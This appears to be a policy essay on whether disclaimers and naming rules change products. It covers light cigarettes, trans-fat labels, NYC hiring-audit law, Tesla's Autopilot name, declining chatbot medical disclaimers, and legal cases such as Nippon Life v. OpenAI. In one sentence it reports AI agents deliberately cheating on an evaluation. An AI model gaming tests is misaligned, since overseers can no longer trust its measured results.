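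Wording matters most where readers understand a notice and see no reason to act on it. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports seven experiments on fund advertisements, in which investors understood the SEC's warning but still expected successful funds to keep succeeding. The remedy that followed from the study, reported in USC Marshall's *Needed*, is to say outright that past performance is irrelevant. The equivalent for a health chatbot might be "In one test, this product underestimated about half of emergencies", which was the result for ChatGPT Health. A company would be reluctant to print that, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

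Warnings also work better when they tell people what to do instead. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton had 400 experienced investors and 596 people without investing experience choose between funds. The standard warning didn't help either group pick the fund with lower fees, but a notice about the benefits of low-fee funds did help the inexperienced group. Similarly, a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which Zhou and colleagues cite, found that frightening health messages worked better when they also told people how to respond to the danger.

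In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 85% of 35,055 chatbot answers to mental health questions already recommended seeing a professional, but only 11% said that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. Many people ask a chatbot because they cannot get an appointment or afford one, so telling them to see a doctor gives them no new option. It might help more to give them the address of a clinic that is open that evening.

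## What naming and labelling rules change in products

A label can protect people who never read it. If a company has to print an embarrassing number on a packet, it may change the recipe to print a better one, which benefits everyone who buys the product. Experiments on readers cannot detect this, because they vary only the label and keep the product the same.

Whether a maker changes its product may depend on what the rule requires the maker to say. A measured label reports a testable property, such as grams of fat per serving, so one way to improve the label is to improve the product. A rule about self-description governs what the maker calls its product, and the maker can usually comply by choosing another word. If so, the boilerplate objection should hold for names and disclaimers but not for measured labels.

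### "Light" cigarettes

From 22 June 2010, American law barred cigarette makers from describing their products as "light", "mild", "low" or anything similar unless the FDA agreed that the product reduced harm. "Light" cigarettes have small holes in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke, so a testing machine records less tar. But many smokers block the holes with their fingers, inhale more deeply or smoke more. According to *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, the evidence suggests that "light" cigarettes have no significant health benefit over ordinary ones.

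The manufacturers replaced the banned words with colours. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and the ultra-light version became Silver. Marlboro, Camel and Newport together had three varieties with blue, gold or silver in the name in 2009 and 33 in 2010, while the number with a banned word fell from 35 to none by 2011. According to Time, Philip Morris told retailers in a brochure that some packaging was changing "but the product remains the same".

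Researchers could check this because manufacturers report each filter's ventilation to the Massachusetts health department. Among 30 Philip Morris varieties, ventilation did not differ significantly before and after the renaming. A year after the ban, 92% of smokers in a national survey said they could easily identify their usual brand, and 68% correctly named the colour of its packet. The three brands' "light" varieties had 33–34% of the market in the first half of 2010 and, under their new names, 30–31% in the second half.

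Alpert et al. (2017) followed the market for longer, using filter reports, sales by tar level and a national survey of about 70,000 people a year. After allowing for existing trends, they found no change in the market share of these cigarettes, in how many smokers used them or in how many new smokers started on them. The estimate for teenage starters is too imprecise (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 2.02) to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

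They also found that the yearly fall in cigarette consumption per person slowed from 6.8% to 4.3% after 2010. This is only weak evidence against the ban, because a large federal tax rise in 2009 had probably made the earlier fall unusually steep.

The FDA tried to treat a renamed cigarette as a new product, which would have needed approval before going on sale. Manufacturers sued, and in 2016 a federal court held that only a physical change could trigger that review. The FDA could still act against misleading labels, and the statute covered "similar descriptors" as well as the listed words, but neither kept Marlboro Gold off the market.

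California's AB 489 has a comparable catch-all that covers phrases implying a health licence as well as protected titles. The cigarette ban suggests that such a clause achieves little unless a regulator is willing to challenge particular substitutes, of which there will be many. In other countries, tobacco companies replaced "light" with "smooth", "subtle" and "superfine", according to the 2026 review *The policy implementation playbook*. Alpert et al. recommend requiring plain packaging and ending the use of names for varieties within a brand, which would leave manufacturers with far fewer words and colours to substitute.

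### Trans fat

Since January 2006, American food makers have had to list the amount of trans fat per serving on the nutrition label. Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, and most of it came from partially hydrogenated oils, which manufacturers added to make food keep longer. The rule did not limit how much trans fat a product could contain, so a company could comply by printing the amount, however large.

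Many companies changed their recipes instead. In *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods*, Otite, Jacobson and colleagues (2013) tracked the labels of 360 brand-name products from 2007, when each had at least 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving, until 2011. Of the 270 products still on sale throughout, 178 (66%) had cut their trans fat. The average content fell by 49%, with a 30% drop in the first year, according to a summary of the data in *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*.

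Shangguan and colleagues (2019) found an even larger effect in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*. They estimated that labelling reduced the artificial trans fat in products by 64.3%, but the 95% confidence interval was wide (37.5% to 91.1%) because only three studies had measured it. Their estimate for sodium was an 8.9% reduction. Printing an amount on a label does not guarantee a large improvement, and salt is probably harder to replace without customers noticing the taste.

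Manufacturers also used a flaw in the American rule, which lets them print "0 g" on anything with less than 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving. This gave them a reason to get below that line, but not necessarily to remove the ingredient. Of the 178 improved products, 146 got below it, but half of those still contained partially hydrogenated oil. Someone who ate several servings of "0 g" biscuits could consume a significant amount of trans fat.

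It is also hard to say how much of the improvement the label caused. The 2007 survey began a year after the rule took effect, so it missed products that manufacturers had already changed, and it had no comparison group of unlabelled food. Lawsuits, bad publicity and New York City's restrictions on restaurants also encouraged companies to cut trans fat. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* found only modelling studies of trans-fat labels, and no empirical study that had isolated their effect. Some food still contained partially hydrogenated oils after labelling began. In 2015 the FDA decided that these oils were no longer generally recognised as safe, which led to their removal from most food from 2018.

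Brazil's experience is more mixed. In 2012 it tightened the criteria for advertising food as free of trans fat. *Evaluating Trans‐Fatty Acids Labelling in Packaged Foods Sold in Brazil* examined thousands of products from a large supermarket chain and found that the share with ingredients that might contain industrial trans fat fell from 50.6% in 2010 to 36.4% in 2013. The share was 28.5% in 2020, after another rule had restricted the trans fat content itself.

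But some manufacturers also reworded their ingredient lists. *Trans-Fat Labeling in Packaged Foods Sold in Brazil Before and After Changes* found that between 2010 and 2013, specific names for the ingredient became less common on labels and vaguer ones such as "vegetable fat" became more common. Bread and cereal products improved most, while sauces and soups got slightly worse. In 2020, 24.1% of foods that declared 0 grams of trans fat listed an ingredient that could be a source of it.

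The 2012 rule let manufacturers make a claim only if they met a measured limit. The FTC similarly demanded evidence for "robot lawyer" advertisements. Rules like these can reward a better product, although a company can always drop the claim instead.

### Bias audits for hiring software

New York City has tried labelling AI tools with measured results. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which lets an employer use an automated employment decision tool, such as a program that scores job applications, only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

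The main number in the audit is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though rejected applicants could use that ratio as evidence in a discrimination case.

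An easier option for an employer is to avoid having to publish the label at all. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output replaces human judgment, overrules it or carries more weight than any other factor. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several need not publish anything, and outsiders can rarely tell how much weight the recruiters give it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over whether the law covers them as "unfettered".

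Employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting this result, because an employer with no report may have broken the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition.

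Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8, but not every employer with a hiring tool published one. Employers with worse results may have decided that they were not covered, and the study could not establish whether any had.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

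Existing reports are also harder to compare than food labels. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city leaves auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify further problems with data reliability and with which demographic groups the audits include. Their company sells auditing software, so it has an interest in more thorough audits, but the problems are real for anyone comparing two employers.

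Counting published reports cannot show whether any vendor made its software fairer. To find that out, researchers would have to test the same tools repeatedly, including those whose users never published an audit.

### Tesla's "Autopilot"

For years Tesla sold driver-assistance software under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", though a driver had to stay alert and ready to take over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found both names misleading, according to its announcement *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" or have its licence to sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

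Tesla complied and stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, as the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026).

In an update at the end of February, Tesla renamed "Navigate on Autopilot" to "Navigate on Autosteer". Tesla said in the release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9* (2026) reproduces, that the renaming "does not change the way your features behave". Teslarati's *Tesla ships out update that brings massive change to two big features* attributes the new names to the California case.

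The same notes list separate changes to how Full Self-Driving behaves. Some sound like safety improvements, such as better handling of school buses, but others do not. A speed profile called "Mad Max" drives faster and changes lanes more often, and by default the driver no longer has to press the brake to confirm that the car should start driving itself. The DMV's case was about marketing, so it gave the agency no authority over these changes.

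Tesla also stopped including automatic steering in new cars in January 2026, before the deadline. Buyers had received it as part of basic Autopilot for nearly seven years, and now had to pay for a subscription to get it, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Discontinuing Autopilot made it easier for Tesla to stop advertising under that name, but Tesla could have satisfied the DMV by renaming the feature, and Electrek attributed the decision to weak demand and profits. The decision did not make the steering software safer, and it gave buyers a reason to subscribe to a more automated system.

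A new name may still prevent some harm even if the software is the same, because drivers may watch the road more closely when a car is no longer advertised as having an autopilot. Tesla is suing to overturn the California DMV's false advertising ruling and argues that the DMV never proved that anyone was confused. But Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla's own survey found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

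Rules about the car's behaviour have changed the software more than naming rules have. In December 2023, after a federal investigation into crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and added alerts to keep drivers attentive. A newer federal investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes while using Full Self-Driving, and renaming the software could not fix those faults.

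In Europe, Tesla has changed both the name and the software of Full Self-Driving. When Dutch regulators approved the system in April 2026, they emphasised that it was more restrictive than the American version, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Tesla began calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites only in October, while it was seeking approval in other countries. The restrictions came before the new name, so they cannot have resulted from it.

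### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Chatbots have moved in a direction that the boilerplate objection does not predict. Their developers have been removing disclaimers.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025. The study used 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. It also used 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, with prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Each model received each question or image three times between February and April 2025.

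The researchers counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it said explicitly that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They searched for such phrases by computer and also reviewed answers by hand. For text questions, disclaimers almost vanished:

| Year of the models | Text models tested | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Results for individual models |
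|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | 6% to 16.5% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | Up to 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | 0% to 2.1% |

The starting point comes from a single model, and another model accounts for most of the 2024 average. The paper's estimate of a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year comes from a line fitted to only four yearly averages. But the decline does not depend on which companies were in the sample. OpenAI's models went from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and 0% with GPT-4.5. Google's fell from 57.2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

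The results for images are less clear. The paper reports that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but its own figures for the four 2025 models average about 10%. Gemini 2.0 Flash still included a disclaimer with 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only with skin photographs, 3.1% of the time. Disclaimers on images therefore became much rarer at most companies, but remained more common overall than the reported 1.05%.

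Sharma and colleagues did not count "I suggest you consult your physician" as a disclaimer, so a disclaimer rate of 0.97% does not mean that 99% of answers left the patient without a referral. Rates of disclaimers and referrals can differ greatly, as the *Curbside Chatbots* study of mental health questions found. Sharma and colleagues also sent their questions to the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they would not have seen a permanent notice such as "AI can make mistakes" in the window of a consumer app.

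Even when disclaimers were common, the models did not put them where a doctor would have. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its mental health answers but to only 0.3% of its answers on drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can poison someone. The image models did somewhat better, including more disclaimers for high-risk images than for low-risk ones.

#### Why developers might drop a free sentence

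A disclaimer in every answer takes up the user's time and makes the product seem less confident, so a company competing for users may prefer to leave it out. The boilerplate objection, that companies will add disclaimers whenever a rule gives them a reason, depends on disclaimers having almost no downside for the company. That is true of a sentence at the bottom of a web page, but if it were true of all disclaimers, developers would have had little reason to remove them.

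Sharma and colleagues could not establish why the disclaimers disappeared, because developers do not publish enough about how they train their models. They found that the more accurately a model interpreted images, the fewer disclaimers it included (*r* = −0.64). Developers may have decided that better models needed fewer warnings, or the newer models may have been both more accurate and more fluent for unrelated reasons.

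A rule that required a disclaimer in each answer would therefore change the output, and developers would have to reverse the trend away from disclaimers to obey it. That counts against a strict reading of step 2 of the objection, that the output stays the same. The diagnosis or dose beside the disclaimer could stay the same, though, and the experiments on readers give little reason to expect a fixed sentence to change what patients do.

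The fall in disclaimers also happened without a general legal duty to include them in medical answers, so it does not show how companies respond to such a duty. It matters for evaluating later laws because, without those laws, disclaimers might have disappeared entirely. Finding few disclaimers in 2027 would therefore not prove that a law had failed.

The tests ended more than eight months before AB 489 took effect. Repeating them on current models would not measure compliance with that law, which bans implied claims to hold a licence and does not require disclaimers. Researchers would need to ask the models about their qualifications as well as about symptoms. They would also struggle to find a comparison group, since a developer that changes a model to comply with California law will often give the same model to users elsewhere.

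### OpenAI's terms of October 2025

While disclaimers were disappearing from answers, similar wording remained in the contracts. OpenAI's revised usage policy, published on 29 October 2025, prohibits using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice", without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

People on social media soon claimed that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical and legal advice. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that this was untrue and the restriction was not new. "Model behavior remains unchanged," Singhal wrote. An earlier version of the policy had already barred developers who built on OpenAI's models from providing tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional.

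Read literally, the policy may be broken by a person who is alone and asks ChatGPT which dose to take, even though the model is working as OpenAI intended when it answers. The restriction applies to the customer, so it may help OpenAI in a dispute over who was responsible for the advice, but it does not make the model less likely to give that advice.

No new law forced OpenAI to publish this wording, so the episode is not direct evidence about claim-based rules. It does show how easily a company can separate what it says about a product from what the product does. OpenAI's current terms of use would already satisfy a regulator that accepted a clause in them as proof that a chatbot does not give medical advice.

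### When a label gives a reason to improve the product

The difference between measured labels and self-description accounts for much of what companies did, but not all of it. It helps to compare the cheapest way of obeying each rule with the usual response:

| Rule | Cheapest way to comply | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on "light" cigarettes | Choose another name | Colour names on the same cigarettes |
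| US trans-fat label | Print the existing amount | Less trans fat, often just enough to print "0 g" |
| New York City bias audits | Decide that the tool is not covered | Few published audits |
| California's case over "Autopilot" | Stop using the word | New names for the same features |

Trans fat is the exception, because manufacturers did more than the rule required. They presumably expected shoppers, retailers or journalists to react to a bad number, and they could switch to other oils. A label that reports a measurement is unlikely to have much effect if buyers have no alternative or if the manufacturer cannot improve the product at a reasonable cost.

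Local Law 144 shows that a measurement is of little use if the company with the worst result can avoid publishing it. Food makers could not avoid the trans-fat label by saying that fat was only one factor in their biscuits. A law on chatbots could avoid this loophole by covering every product that answers medical questions for the public, whatever its maker says it is for. Whether the law applied would then depend on what the product does, and the law would require a label showing a measured result.

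"Light" cigarettes show that a label can mislead even when it is based on a real test. The word referred to tar levels measured by a machine, and manufacturers lowered those levels by making holes in the filter that diluted the smoke during the test but that smokers often covered with their fingers. If a health chatbot had to display the share of emergencies it underestimates, its developers might similarly improve the figure by training it on textbook cases like those in the test. The chatbot could still miss the same emergencies when a frightened person described them badly.

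A regulator could make this harder by keeping the test cases secret, replacing them regularly and writing them in the words patients use. It would also need to test the finished app, including any filters and hidden instructions. Such testing costs far more than checking whether a sentence is present.

Rules about how AI systems describe themselves can occasionally change the product too, such as when a developer has to stop its model from inventing licence numbers. Adding a notice to accompany the product, like the one that lets makers of legal software in Texas avoid the ban on unlicensed practice, doesn't require changing how the product behaves.

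## Legal advice: disclaimers and the rules on unlicensed practice

In Texas, selling a will-writing program does not count as practising law if the program clearly states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. Most states have no such exemption for software makers, so their courts have to examine what a program did for the person using it.

### What counts as practising law

State definitions of legal practice are broad. In its complaint against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes a 1933 definition from the Illinois Supreme Court that covers court papers, legal instruments of all kinds and "in general, all advice to clients". The definition California's courts have used since 1922 includes legal advice and the drafting of contracts. Texas's definition covers any service that requires legal skill or knowledge.

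Taken literally, these definitions would cover anyone who helps a neighbour with a form. Courts have narrowed them by asking how closely the help fits one person's situation. Judge Betty Fletcher (2007) reviewed California courts' approach in *In re Reynoso*, a case about bankruptcy software. People who file for bankruptcy may keep certain property under rules called exemptions. Typing a filer's answers into the official form is clerical work, which needs no licence. A manual that explains exemptions to the general public may also be allowed. But telling a filer to claim a car as exempt under a particular section of the code is legal advice.

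Americans may do their own legal work because they have a right to go to court without a lawyer. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that this exception does not cover a friend who does the work for them. Kalish traces the restrictions on unlicensed practice to worries about incompetence and competition. In 1841, an Illinois court wanted to protect clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later, lawyers faced competition from corporations, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from selling legal services too. Fischer, in *Policing the Self-Help Legal Market*, asks whether such rules protect consumers or a "legal cartel".

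The distinction between legal information and legal advice worked for books, because authors write without knowing each reader's situation. A chatbot given someone's letters and court dates will usually tailor its answer to them unless its developer has trained or instructed it not to. Most of the responses in the audit by Escher and colleagues went beyond information and gave advice.

### Quicken Family Lawyer and the Texas exemption

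Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that Parsons Technology sold in the 1990s, did more than a book of forms. According to StudyBuddy Pro's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, the program asked users questions to work out which of about 100 forms they needed, helped them fill in the form and adapted it to their state's law. Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor, appeared on screen as a guide.

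The committee that enforces the Texas ban on unlicensed legal practice sued Parsons Technology over its legal software. The committee had six lawyers and three lay members, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.* *Texas Judge Bans Law Software* (Oakes, 1999) reported that federal judge Barefoot Sanders in Dallas barred Parsons from distributing the program on 22 January 1999. His reasoning left software makers little room to avoid the ban, since even advising someone whether to file a form requires legal skill and knowledge, according to the Casebriefs summary.

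The program already had a disclaimer, but this did not exempt it from the rules on unlicensed practice. The first time a user opened the program, it displayed a notice that it offered forms and general information and could not determine whether a form suited the user's situation.

The Texas legislature then changed the definition of legal practice. Section 81.101(c) of the Government Code excludes designing, publishing or selling books, forms, software or similar products if the products "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice. The federal appeals court vacated the ban that summer, so Parsons could sell the program in Texas again.

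The amendment required Parsons, at most, to make its existing warning more prominent and match it to the statutory wording. The interview, the choice of forms and the forms themselves could stay the same. Selling the program was unlicensed practice in January but no longer was by July, provided it carried the required warning.

Disclaimers like this are now standard in the industry. The self-help publisher Nolo tells readers that its text is no substitute for personalised advice from a lawyer, and the document service LegalZoom has long told customers that it is neither a law firm nor a substitute for an attorney. Texas law is probably only part of the reason, because disclaimers may also help companies when customers sue.

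The first two steps of the boilerplate objection are that firms change only the wording and that output stays the same. The Texas exemption is probably about as clear an example of both as legal history will provide, because it requires only a statement. But legislators were trying to let Texans buy Quicken Family Lawyer, not to improve it, and they used a disclaimer to lift a ban. Nobody appears to have measured whether the disclaimer has sent any Texan to a lawyer, which is the subject of the third step.

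The exemption may also cover chatbots, since they are software. A line under every legal answer saying that the answer does not replace an attorney's advice would probably be conspicuous enough, but a clause deep in the terms of use might not be. "AI can make mistakes" would not qualify because it does not mention attorneys.

### Bankruptcy software that chose for its users

The owner of the software in *In re Reynoso*, who was not a lawyer, made a bolder promise than Parsons had. Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' access to the program, the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. He typed in his debts, income and property, and the software produced a full set of forms. It also chose the exemptions and cited the section of California law behind them. Reynoso testified that he never typed in the section number.

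The website called the software "an expert system" that knew the law and compared the service to that of a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer", but the completed bankruptcy forms contradicted these claims. In response to an official question about what Reynoso had paid for help with the bankruptcy, the software omitted the $219 payment. It stated on Reynoso's behalf, under penalty of perjury, that the debtor had prepared everything alone and that "no one gave me legal advice".

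Fletcher, writing for the appeals court, held that the company had practised law. It had claimed legal expertise, and its software had gone far beyond typing by selecting exemptions and deciding where each piece of information belonged. Together these amounted to "personalized — albeit automated — counsel". The statement that nobody had given advice did not change that conclusion. The courts also found that the company had hidden its role and its fee, which they treated as deceptive. The bankruptcy court had fined the company, ordered it to return a year's fees to customers in northern California and barred it from preparing bankruptcy petitions there.

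Ziinet might have fallen outside the Texas definition of legal practice if its website had carried the right notice, although federal bankruptcy law would still have applied. In California, the court compared what the company said with what the software did.

The judgment rests on both the advertising of legal expertise and the choice of exemption, so it doesn't settle cases where one is missing. In a footnote, the court expresses no view on whether "software alone" could practise law. The judgment therefore leaves open how the rules apply to a general chatbot that picks the same exemption but has never advertised legal expertise.

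In a later case, over free bankruptcy software from the nonprofit Upsolve, the court came closer to judging software purely by what it does. Conventus Law reports that users had to tick a box acknowledging that the software "acts entirely at my own direction" and could not provide legal services. The court held that most of the software's functions were not legal practice, but that its "Exemption Editor" was, because it filled in the exemption statute automatically.

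A developer can learn from a ruling like this which feature to change. Upsolve could require users to choose their own exemptions and leave the rest of its program as it is. This would change more than the program's wording, but it might not help users, since someone who picks the wrong exemption can lose a car.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The largest test so far began on 4 March 2026, when Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer in 2022 for ending her disability benefits. In January 2024 she settled, gave up all related claims and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring the case again. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to challenge the settlement, and the lawyer replied that nobody could reopen the case.

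According to the complaint, Dela Torre uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT concluded that she was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted, to reopen the case. The motion relied on a real rule that lets federal courts reopen a judgment for reasons including an opposing party's misconduct. But it used that ground against Dela Torre's own former lawyer, a mistake a competent lawyer would probably catch.

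The court refused in February 2025, finding that she had merely had second thoughts. She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit. According to the complaint, she filed 21 more motions in the first case and 44 motions and similar requests in the second. One filing cited a 2013 decision with a reference that led to unrelated cases. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the decision, it gave the same false reference and a summary.

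Nippon infers from such matches, and from the style and icons of the filings, that ChatGPT wrote them. Nippon wants about $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order permanently barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. That order would be much broader than the one against DoNotPay, which restricted only advertising. To obey it, OpenAI would have to change what ChatGPT writes for people in Illinois.

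#### The statute Nippon chose

Nippon relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, which forbids any "person" to practise law, or present themselves as providing legal services, without a licence. Kalish points out that the 1917 ban on corporations selling legal services is the obvious fit for a company like OpenAI, but Nippon did not plead it.

The choice allows OpenAI to argue that only a person can practise law and that its chatbot has no legal knowledge or skill to apply. OpenAI made both arguments in its May 2026 motion to dismiss the case, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The personhood argument would matter less under the 1917 act, because the question would be whether a corporation had provided a legal service.

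#### A tool or an adviser

OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT is "a helpful tool and research aid" and that Dela Torre was entitled to use it while representing herself. Whether her arguments were appropriate was for her and the judge in her cases to decide.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting it both ways by praising ChatGPT's legal help while calling it a mere predictor of words. The two positions can be reconciled, since a book of court forms also helps people without knowing any law. A better objection is that ChatGPT can read a lawyer's letter and tell the client not to trust it, which no book can do. *In re Reynoso* also shows that a court can treat automated guidance as legal practice and hold the company responsible. In that case, however, Ziinet was advertised as an expert, whereas Nippon's complaint quotes no advertisement offering ChatGPT as a lawyer.

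In its reply, Nippon shifted its focus from ChatGPT to OpenAI. According to Kalish, it argued that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools, that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model, and that the company knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. Nippon also cited an OpenAI report on a security incident, which described AI agents taking deliberate steps to cheat on an evaluation. This evidence bears mostly on Nippon's other two claims, that OpenAI interfered with the settlement and assisted an abuse of the courts. Even for those claims, automatically reading a chat is not the same as knowing about a contract and wanting a user to break it.

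The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026.

#### Terms of use as a shield and as evidence

OpenAI and Nippon both rely on OpenAI's terms. RTÉ reports that OpenAI cites users' agreement not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon cites the October 2025 restriction on tailored legal advice, arguing that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for legal help and waited until then to forbid it.

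OpenAI's earlier policy already placed a similar restriction on developers, which weakens Nippon's argument. OpenAI's argument has a larger weakness, because although Dela Torre may have accepted the terms, Nippon, which says it paid $300,000 as a result, never did. Licensing laws also protect courts and opponents, so a client's consent would not normally excuse an unlicensed adviser.

The October policy came too late to affect most of the events in the complaint, and it does not seem to have stopped later users either. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* found that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request. If a company's terms forbid a use that its product still performs, the terms give a future plaintiff evidence that the company foresaw the use. That evidence might make the disclaimer costly to the company, whereas the boilerplate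 objection depends on disclaimers costing nothing.

### Who benefits and who pays

The best argument for tolerating AI legal help is that many of its users would otherwise have none. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, whose author worked at a firm that represents defendants, describes going to court alone as a necessity for people who cannot get a lawyer. AI gives them the language to be heard. But the author also saw filings that looked "increasingly professional while remaining legally unsound".

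Two large studies have looked for the effect in American federal courts. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, and Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) used about 2.8 million. Both left out cases filed by prisoners. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports Shah and Levy's figures on outcomes.

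| Cases in which people represented themselves | Before generative AI | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of federal civil cases (plaintiffs only) | 11.33% | 16.94% | Cohen-Sasson |
| Dismissed | About 60% | 63% | Shah and Levy |
| Settled | About 20% | About 23% | Shah and Levy |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% | Shah and Levy |

The share was almost flat before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It then rose by about three percentage points a year and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Lawyers filed only slightly fewer cases, so Cohen-Sasson found no clear evidence that plaintiffs were replacing lawyers with chatbots.

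Neither study shows that AI caused the increase. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI in the text, using three features of style and a threshold based on complaints from before ChatGPT. After allowing for false alarms, 13.9% of later complaints written without a court template appeared to involve AI. That figure covers only civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other statutes. In Shah and Levy's sample of 1,600 complaints, the share that appeared to involve AI rose from almost nothing to more than 18% in 2026, according to Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*.

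Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI detectors are unreliable and that Shah and Levy blame poor litigants for using the one resource they can afford. The first point is fair, though Cohen-Sasson's comparison with older complaints partly answers it. The true share could also be higher if detectors miss text that people have edited.

Complaints with signs of AI cited more cases than other complaints, and courts dismissed them more often (61.1% compared with 53.6%). AI may have produced bad arguments, or it may have helped people file weak claims that they would not otherwise have filed. Habitual litigants do not explain the pattern, because complaints with signs of AI were also more likely to come from someone who appeared in the data for the first time.

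The outcome rates don't show the growth in the number of cases. People representing themselves filed 41,490 cases in fiscal 2025, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. If 23% of those settle, there will be about 9,500 settlements, more than twice as many as in an average earlier year. Some of these plaintiffs will have received money they were owed, while others will have been paid because settling cost less than fighting the case.

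At the current rate, about 26,000 of the same cases would end in dismissal, many after a defendant has paid a lawyer to respond. These cases also add to courts' work. Shah and Levy found that in 2025 they generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Judges can sanction people who abuse the process, but usually only after the other side has answered several motions.

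Federal lawsuits are also a poor sample of legal problems. Most evictions and debt claims go through state courts, where the person without a lawyer is often the defendant. Someone who drops a claim after learning from a chatbot that it is hopeless never appears in court records.

On this evidence, a ban on AI legal advice would be too broad. If Nippon's account is right, its losses came from false citations and from encouragement to continue a case that a court had closed. A developer could work on both problems without stopping its model from explaining an eviction notice.

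### Replacing the practice test

Some reforms would regulate what providers claim to be instead of the advice they give. England and Wales already come close to this. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a few activities, such as conducting litigation, but anyone may give general legal advice as long as they do not pose as a solicitor. New York's amended S7263 also moves toward this approach by focusing on impersonation. This approach keeps help available and avoids some of the free-speech difficulties at issue in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a Supreme Court case about restrictions on what therapists say to clients. It would not help Nippon, because ChatGPT did not have to pose as a lawyer to draft the motions.

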